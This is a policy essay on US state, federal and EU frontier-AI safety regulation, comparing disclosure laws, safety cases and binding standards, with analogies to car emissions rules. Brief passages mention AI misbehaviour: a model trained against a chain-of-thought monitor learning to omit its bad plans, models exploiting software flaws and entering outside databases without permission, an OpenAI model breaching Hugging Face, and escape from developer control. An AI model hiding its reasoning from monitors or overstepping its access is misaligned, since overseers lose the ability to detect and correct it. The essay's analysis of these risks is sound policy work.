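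Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could learn little from them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may turn up in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence of harm in its files than one that investigates openly, even if its product is more dangerous.

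A long run without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Such calls can be sincere and correct, but this history is a reason to ask who will do the research and by when.

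Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers can do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing such limits, for example a ban on certain uses, but think it is a reason to adopt the procedural rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Their fifteen suggestions include registering large models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and letting courts compare one developer's safety documents with another's.

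The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more disclosure, and Casper and colleagues do not insist that governments immediately prescribe a particular monitor. But Casper and colleagues probably underrate how hard it is to turn paperwork into evidence about a technique. An incident report can show that a monitor missed something, but finding out how much harm the monitor prevents requires comparing similar systems with and without it, preferably while skilled testers try to evade it.

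The main question is who has to make that comparison, and what happens if nobody does. Under California's old rule, carmakers had no duty when no devices were certified, so the companies with the most expertise benefited from staying silent. The rule for new medicines is the opposite, because a company cannot sell a drug unless it can show that the drug is safe and effective. Applying that rule to every AI model would go far beyond requiring proven techniques.

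A law could instead require large developers to test promising techniques, give outside evaluators access and report the results, with penalties for refusing. Developers would not have to adopt a technique until the results were good enough. This would keep the central principle of a technology-following rule while removing much of the incentive to withhold evidence. It would do less for techniques that nobody has invented yet, since developers could not test them.

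### Tests of maturity

A law of this kind must define "good enough". California's criteria covered cost, durability, continued reliability and supply. The car safety and clean air cases add side effects and objective measurement. Experience with emissions tests shows why a technique must also keep working when it is used to measure compliance. Together, these suggest seven tests for an AI technique.

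1. Effect in real use: the technique reduces harm, or a well-supported proxy for it, in products people actually use, compared with similar products without it. American carmakers have to test cars that have been on the road for 10,000 miles, 50,000 miles and longer, without first screening out badly maintained ones. For an AI filter, the equivalent would be measurements on real traffic months after release.

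2. Reliability: the technique keeps working across different users, languages, long sessions and new versions of a model, and evaluators know roughly how often it fails. A high average is not enough if it fails nearly every time someone asks in Swahili.

3. Known side effects: evaluators have measured what else the technique does, including false alarms, delays, loss of privacy and refusals of legitimate requests. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on ten million of them. Some of the engine adjustments that carmakers used before 1975 made cars drive worse and burn more fuel, which encouraged owners to tamper with the controls.

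4. A test outsiders can run: qualified people who do not work for the developer can repeat the test and get about the same result. They need a written procedure and enough access to the model to carry it out.

5. Cost: the full cost of installing and running the technique, including any loss of performance, is reasonable for the harm it prevents. This has to hold for every firm the rule covers, or the rule has to exempt the firms for which it does not.

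6. More than one supplier: developers can get the technique from at least two independent sources, or build it themselves from published methods. Otherwise a mandate could give one company a monopoly. California also checked whether a manufacturer was financially stable and could produce enough devices for most cars.

7. Continued effect once firms are judged by it: the technique still reduces harm when developers have a strong reason to score well on it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did well on emissions tests without being as clean on the road. An AI developer might similarly train a model until its chain of thought contained nothing alarming. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, but the model might only have learned to leave its bad plans out of the text.

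## The case for requiring disclosure and safety plans first

Outsiders could not apply those seven tests to most AI techniques today, because developers hold most of the data. Supporters of disclosure and safety plans would therefore start by requiring large developers to publish how they manage risk, report what goes wrong and let others check their work. Governments would then use this information to decide which techniques to require.

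Bommasani and colleagues set out a well-known version of this position in 2025 under the phrase "trust but verify". They took no side on any particular bill. They recommended public reporting to clear standards, legal protection for employees who report dangers, incident reporting, and protection for outside researchers. They also warned that early decisions about a technology can shape policy for a long time, as they did with the internet. By the same reasoning, a state that starts with disclosure laws may have trouble moving to anything stricter.

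### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding how specific a legal requirement should be. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a specific rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a broad principle. For AI, a principle might be that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and a rule might prescribe the protocol for testing them. Most requirements fall between the two, and the same law can be specific about some things and general about others.

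A specific rule makes sense when experts understand the risk well and know what conduct reduces it. A specific rule also helps when firms badly need to know in advance what is legal, or when their interests differ so much from the public's that they would probably interpret a principle to suit themselves. A broad principle is better when the risk is new or keeps changing, good practice is still developing, legal certainty matters less than other aims, and firms already want roughly what the regulator wants.

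The legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards then has to fill in the details. Schuett and colleagues would give the job to whoever has the expertise, can update the text quickly and has interests close to the public's. A legislature or regulator that delegates the job should also be able to supervise the result.

The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices from a British government list. It places testing for dangerous abilities near the principle end. The hardest part of such testing is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. A tester who does this badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The best methods differ between models, and each developer knows its own models best. Schuett and colleagues would therefore have the law require adequate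 testing but leave the methods to developers, though it might also list the kinds of ability to test and give outside testers a role. For now, they would keep even the voluntary standards fairly general.

Requirements to report to governments and the public should mostly be specific rules. Officials know roughly what information they want, and many developers already publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold information, so a vague duty to be transparent might produce very little disclosure. A regulator can write the list of required disclosures itself, since governments routinely collect information.

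This is close to what supporters of disclosure want, with exact duties to report and general duties to manage risk. But Schuett and colleagues recommend pairing these duties with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and with an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. They expect the requirements to become more specific as good practice emerges.

One of their seven stated assumptions is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Under their own framework, that is a reason for specific rules, but they keep the rules general and rely on close oversight to compensate. A government that passed the principles but never hired the inspectors would let companies interpret their own duties when leniency saves them money.

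### Safety cases

A regulator that sets a broad principle needs a way to tell whether a company has met it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

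A safety case has four parts. The objective is the standard for what counts as safe enough. In the paper's illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. The scope covers the model, its safeguards and the people who will have access to it. The arguments are the reasons why the system meets the objective within that scope, and the evidence supports each step.

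In the illustration, the developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. To support this, the developer asks experts which abilities would be dangerous, tests the model for each one and brings in outside testers. It also leaves a margin for the improvement that better tools and instructions might bring over a year. Once the model's abilities use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

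A safety case goes further than the companies' published safety frameworks, which cover all of a developer's models. The developer also has to explain why following the framework makes a particular model safe enough, and the reviewer assumes the model is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

Buhl and colleagues think a legal duty to write a safety case suits a field without settled methods because the duty does not specify any technique. A developer could rely on a chain-of-thought monitor this year and replace it next year, as long as the new argument held up. The duty would also draw on the developer's own expertise, and writing out the argument may expose gaps that a checklist would miss.

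Critics in industries that already use safety cases say that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. The figure of one in ten million also looks far more exact than any current AI test could justify.

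A more basic problem is that once a model is capable enough, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems. Requiring safety cases would at least make that gap visible, but a regulator would still have to be willing to reject a weak case.

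### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. If they change the framework in an important way, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

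New York and Illinois adopted much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as closely mirroring California's and New York's. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the three laws as layers of one system, with transparency from California, an oversight office from New York and audits from Illinois. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, gives the Illinois reporting deadline and maximum penalty.

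| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million per violation |
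| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

The biggest difference is the Illinois audit requirement. Independent auditors will check each year whether a company has complied with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The framework must address catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or major property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

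Two think tanks published long studies of these laws in the autumn of 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This support is notable because the institute generally favours free markets. The R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, disagrees. It listed New York's law among the ten worst state AI policies and complained that such laws create "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting duties.

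The other study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented incidents. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on choices the state makes now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first.

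Experts wrote the Carnegie study, but some of them also have a stake in the subject. Since working on the study, one has joined the California office that receives the incident reports and another has joined Anthropic. California's law had been in force for only about ten months when the two studies came out, so it was too early to tell whether the law had made any model safer.

### The European code

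The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains one way to meet these duties, and developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI cites American companies' signatures on the code as evidence that parts of a frontier safety system already exist.

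The two main safety documents a company must produce under the code are a framework describing how it reduces risk across its models and a report on each model showing how it complies with that framework. The company has to consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that level, add safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

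The model report is therefore closer to a safety case than anything the three American states require. It also contains much more detail than a state framework, and some of it goes to the regulator rather than the public.

### Building capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the fullest argument for building government capacity before writing detailed rules. It assumes that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years; that nobody knows what abilities or dangers such AI would have; that a technology with so much military value will need some government oversight; and that the institutions to provide this oversight take years to build.

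If all four are true, a government that waits until it knows which rules it needs will not have the staff or information to write them well, but one that writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to predict how home taping would develop just before personal computers made the law largely obsolete. They also cite California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the bill passed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

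Winter and Bullock's alternative is to spend heavily on preparation while putting little burden on developers. Governments would hire more AI experts at better pay, evaluate models themselves, help companies protect their weights and legally protect employees who warn of danger. SB 53 protects only some of these employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock would spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such measures, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost.

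Winter and Bullock distinguish between publishing safety plans and reporting confidentially to the government. Publication lets academics and campaigners examine a company's plans at no cost to the state. Confidential reports can contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but an agency must be able to store and understand them. Winter and Bullock think most states cannot do this, so they would give the work to the federal government. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The affected companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

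Outside audits would come next, and binding limits would follow only if the evidence showed they were needed. One objection is that officials with more power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise them, and that most of the proposed measures, such as testing and hiring, give officials knowledge rather than power over companies. For the same reason, they don't propose expanding emergency powers, and they cite the government's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse such powers.

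Their case for building capacity early is strong because it holds whether or not strict rules turn out to be necessary. They are less convincing on when to stop preparing and act. They would regulate once the need becomes clear, but they also argue that institutions tend to recognise exponential trends too late, as epidemiologists did with COVID-19 in early 2020. A well-staffed agency would respond faster than an unprepared one but could still wait too long.

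### How much a plan commits a company to

A company that must follow its own published plan has a reason to promise less. If it commits to three rounds of outside testing and completes two, it has broken the law. A rival that promises only "appropriate testing" and completes one round may have complied.

A company that breaks its promise is also hard to catch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough."

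Supporters can reply that a public plan lets customers, journalists and other developers compare promises, and that the legal duty makes those promises harder to drop quietly. Under SB 53, Anthropic could still abandon its promise to pause training, but it would have to give its reasons publicly. Legislators who want stricter rules can also use a nearly empty plan as evidence.

Illinois's audits help detect companies that don't follow their safety plans, but a company with a weak plan could pass every year. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether the plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. That would be a considerable improvement, though it requires people to agree to some extent on what an adequate plan contains. Safety cases would help because they give the auditor an argument to test.

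Incident reporting has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the law defines an incident. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses two cases from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the European AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly responsible. If companies can lawfully leave out incidents like these, regulators will learn least about near-disasters, which are often the most useful cases for preventing actual disasters.

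### Whether disclosure replaces standards

The political objection is that regulation may stop at disclosure. Legislators can say they have dealt with AI safety, and companies can say they already comply with a safety law.

The history of the state laws partly supports this objection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 omits, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Critics had called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, so omitting it may have avoided an early mistake. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 itself after lobbying by the technology industry.

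New York's law was cut back further. The Carnegie Endowment reported at the time that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. That version also included an audit requirement, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says lawmakers removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Both provisions would have given the state more control over what developers could do, though neither would have named a technique.

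Supporters reply that the realistic alternative was often no law. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill in 2024 and signed the milder one a year later. Illinois then required audits within ten months of California's law, so the first law did not prevent a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the rest of the industry in lobbying against the Illinois bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

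Disclosure laws can lead to stronger laws, but not automatically. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general make rules under the law. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Even if the reports show that a particular monitor works very well, California will need a new law to require it.

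Companies' reports may not show which filter works better, because each company writes its framework in its own terms. One may state how often its filter fails, while another states only that it has one. To compare the filters, a regulator would need both companies to run the same test and report the results in the same form. Disclosure laws could require this without requiring either filter, and it would be the most useful addition to them for anyone who wants to choose techniques later.

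Legislators could also decide in advance what will happen when the results arrive. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require every large developer to use a certain type of monitor six months after two independent evaluators find that it meets a set standard. Companies would then know what would end the disclosure stage, although someone would still have to develop a monitor that meets the standard.

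## The case for binding standards set ahead of the technology

An if-then law takes effect only after someone has built a monitor good enough to require. Supporters of technology-forcing rules doubt that developers have enough reason to build one. They want the government to decide how much safety the public needs, set a deadline and let developers work out how to meet it. A developer that missed the deadline would have to hold back its product.

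For example, a law might require that from January 2029 no company run a model that breaks out of a sealed test environment in more than one of every 10,000 attempts. Officials would need a reliable way to count the escapes, but they would not need to know how to build a model that meets this limit.

### Why supporters would not wait

One argument for setting binding standards early is that companies understate what they can do, as American carmakers seem to have done in California in 1964. A regulator that asks an industry what is feasible may therefore set its standard too low. A fixed deadline, like the one Congress set for car exhaust in 1970, gives companies less reason to claim they can't comply. But AI developers who say they can't meet a standard may be telling the truth, since even the researchers who propose safety cases cannot yet write a convincing one for systems much more dangerous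 than today's. An official outside the company will find it hard to tell whether a developer is bluffing.

Another premise is that some harms cannot be undone. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July text of a House bill, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A court can't recall a released pathogen by awarding money afterwards. One objection is that delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a medicine that AI helped discover reaches them. Another is that irreversible harm makes a better case for the power to stop a dangerous model than for a standard set years in advance. But an emergency order works only if someone sees the danger in time, and the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was still being tested when it did so.

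Supporters also say competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage, as it does in the middle range of Han and colleagues' model. Some people in the industry seem to agree. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A binding standard would apply to every covered company at once, so complying would not put a careful company behind its domestic rivals.

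Such a standard could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can most easily afford to comply. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. They have much less control over developers in other countries.

### Competition between countries

At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance said that too many rules could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The argument is that if rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States gives up a lead that its security depends on.

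Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure. It would only if a lead lasts, the rules slow development a lot, and the extra speed brings more security than the rules would have.

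Abiri argues that a lead would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abandoning safeguards to move faster would therefore give an advantage of only months. That is reasonable evidence about the recent past, but a short lead could matter more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Fast copying also weakens the case for a national standard, because a foreign developer that can match an American model within months can reproduce its dangers without the American safeguards.

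Abiri responds to concerns about cost by reporting that companies find well-designed rules make their work smoother and that unclear liability holds them back. He also cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This argument is weaker for technology-forcing rules, because a standard that keeps a company's best model off the market for a year costs far more than one the company can meet by hiring auditors.

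The security argument is better. Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. These dangers would threaten the country that dropped its rules as well as its rivals. A model that escapes from a laboratory in California can damage American hospitals whether or not a Chinese laboratory is close behind. If every government removes its safeguards to get ahead, none gains a lasting lead and all are more exposed. The argument is weaker for military uses, where a rival's lead may itself be the main danger.

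### What Congress is considering

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for a law under which the government, rather than the companies, sets "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, evaluation of models before internal use and before release, and freedom for states to go further than federal law.

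The letter doesn't specify a level of safety or a date, so a rule that required only what the most careful developer does today could satisfy it. The signatories agree on who should set the standard, but it would force developers to create new technology only if the regulator made it strict enough.

The main bills also leave that decision to officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

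Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress's inaction on social media showed what happens when technology companies regulate themselves.

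Government approval of this kind already exists informally. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The MONITOR Act would turn such requests into a legal requirement. But it would control release, so it would not by itself prevent an accident during testing like the one at Hugging Face.

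The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Act's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs says the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

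The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the three bills but say its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

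The FRONTIER Act differs from both because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July. Its main provisions would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their work (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The sponsors say in their announcement (Office of Rep. Obernolte) that this approach "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". Trahan's later revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps the basic approach. The government could block a model it judged dangerous, but it would not tell developers in advance how safe a model had to be.

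A narrower House bill, proposed in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to a technology-forcing performance standard. It would require developers of advanced models to have a guaranteed way to shut them down. Critics of California's SB 1047 had called a similar duty technically infeasible. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement, but that support is not evidence that engineers can guarantee a shutdown.

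The Senate made little progress in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board that month. Warner intends to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

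### When a weak standard makes products less safe

All these bills place their main duties on the companies that develop frontier models. A government could instead regulate the hospitals, banks and software firms that adapt the models for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how regulating those firms instead can go wrong.

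Their model has a regulator and two kinds of firm. A generalist develops a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist develops its system, and the specialist decides how much to add to it. If either firm drops out, neither earns anything.

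In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The generalist raises it from zero to *a*, and the specialist raises it from *a* to *b*. Suppose the finished product earns revenue of 4*b*, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The generalist's profit is then 2*b* − *a*², and the specialist's is 2*b* − (*b* − *a*)². With no rule, each firm adds one unit of safety, so the product's safety is 2 and each firm earns a profit of 3.

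Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8 but sets no requirement for the generalist. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 anyway, and its profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The specialist has to do all the safety work and earns only 0.36, but that is still better than dropping out. The rule has cut the product's safety from 2 to 1.8. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe, while a lower one changes nothing and a somewhat higher one makes it safer.

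Laufer and colleagues find that rules on specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of cases. For this to happen, the generalist must have been willing to invest something in safety without a rule, and the specialist must have been making a profit that the generalist can reduce.

A stronger rule on both firms can leave everyone better off. Suppose the generalist must reach a safety level of 2 and the finished product must reach 4. Each firm then adds two units of safety and earns 4, a third more than with no rule, and the product is twice as safe. Without the rule, each firm pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. The rule commits each firm to do more, provided the other does too.

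In the paper's larger example, one generalist and three specialists choose performance as well as safety. A minimum safety standard for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe, while one for the generalist alone makes all three slightly safer. Applying both keeps that gain and further improves the least safe product. This supports the American bills' focus on frontier developers, but it also suggests that rules for the firms adapting the models would improve safety further.

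The result depends on the generous assumptions that everyone can measure safety and that penalties are strict enough to make firms comply. The model also assumes that the generalist has no rivals, which rules out a race, and that safer products earn more money. The last assumption is plausible for faults that customers notice, but customers may pay nothing extra to protect strangers. In that case, a minimum safety standard would only add to the firms' costs, although the public might still gain.

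The model also assumes that firms can reach any level of safety by spending enough. In the numerical example, they can comply with a required level of up to 8, with the generalist supplying half. Above 8, neither firm can cover its costs, and the product disappears. For AI, the required level might be impossible to reach at any price.

### When nobody can meet or measure the standard

A standard that no developer can meet is in effect a ban, and legislators who would have voted against a ban might pass one without realising it. A company with a safe model can also fail an approval process because no test is good enough to show that the model is safe.

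*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that a requirement for government assessment would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The framework relied on private assessors, an industry that the institute says would have to be built from scratch. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

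If the tests are poor, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until it has approval. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the autumn that would put the burden on the government instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model.

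Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two of the company's models because of their hacking abilities. Vague standards would give officials more discretion to make such decisions, including unfair ones. But under Anthropic's draft, uncertainty about a model's safety would favour the developer, and the risks of the most dangerous models may be the hardest to prove in court. After criticism, the company said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

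Some supporters of strict rules accept that their standard might stop development. They reply that a company should not be allowed to sell a product it cannot show is safe enough, a principle that already applies to new medicines, and that the standard is meant to stop such products. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further with a September bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

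The reply is reasonable where failure could kill very large numbers of people, provided the standard requires evidence that someone could in principle produce. A halt to new models need not remove the ones people already use, and it may be short, as the delay to GPT-5.6 was. But a standard that no safeguard could ever meet would be a permanent ban, and developers would lose their commercial reason to invent better safeguards, which is the main advantage of a technology-forcing rule.

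Developers also need time to invent ways to meet a standard. A company told to meet a new standard next month can only withdraw its model, so some of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait could be useful as well as dangerous. But the draft leaves the government to write the standards, so much of that time could pass before developers know what they have to achieve.

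## Whether a deadline produces the technology: exhaust controls and airbags

In 1970 the US government twice set carmakers a deadline for equipment that no car on sale had. Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90% cuts in exhaust pollution from new cars, starting with 1975 models. The new National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required automatic protection for people in the front seats by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags.

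By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, but carmakers did not start making airbags standard until the late 1980s. Lee and colleagues studied this contrast as a near-natural experiment. Researchers still disagree about why the results were so different.

### The exhaust limits

Senator Edmund Muskie, the 1970 law's chief Senate sponsor, said it should not be "limited by what is or appears to be technologically or economically feasible", according to the National Research Council. He wanted Congress to decide what public health required and leave the engineering to the industry.

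The limits covered carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) gives the figures in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Original limits under the 1970 law | 0.41 (from 1975) | 3.4 (from 1975) | 0.4 (from 1976) |
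| Limits in force for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits in force for 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

A car had to stay within its limits for five years or 50,000 miles. The government could fine a carmaker up to $10,000 for every car that did not comply.

Automakers had said for some time that they had done enough. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper to engineers called "We've done the job—What's next?" Heinen put the national cost of going further at $10 billion and questioned whether exhaust harmed health much at all, according to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016). Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned in 1970 of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

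E. N. Cole, the president of General Motors (GM), made a more careful argument in a letter to Muskie that September, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). He said the 1975 goals were "not technologically possible" in the time allowed. GM's experimental cars had achieved very low emissions, but engineers had built them by hand and could ignore cost, durability and the way customers treat their cars, which they could not do in mass production. Cole asked Congress to let a government official decide, before the limits took effect, whether the technology existed. This would have made the law follow technology rather than force its development, but Congress kept the deadline.

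Cole was right that a good laboratory result is not a product, but we can't tell whether he was right about 1975, because the original limits did not take effect that year.

### Converters and unleaded petrol

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust system and contains small amounts of metals such as platinum and palladium. As hot exhaust passes over the metals, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide turn into water and carbon dioxide.

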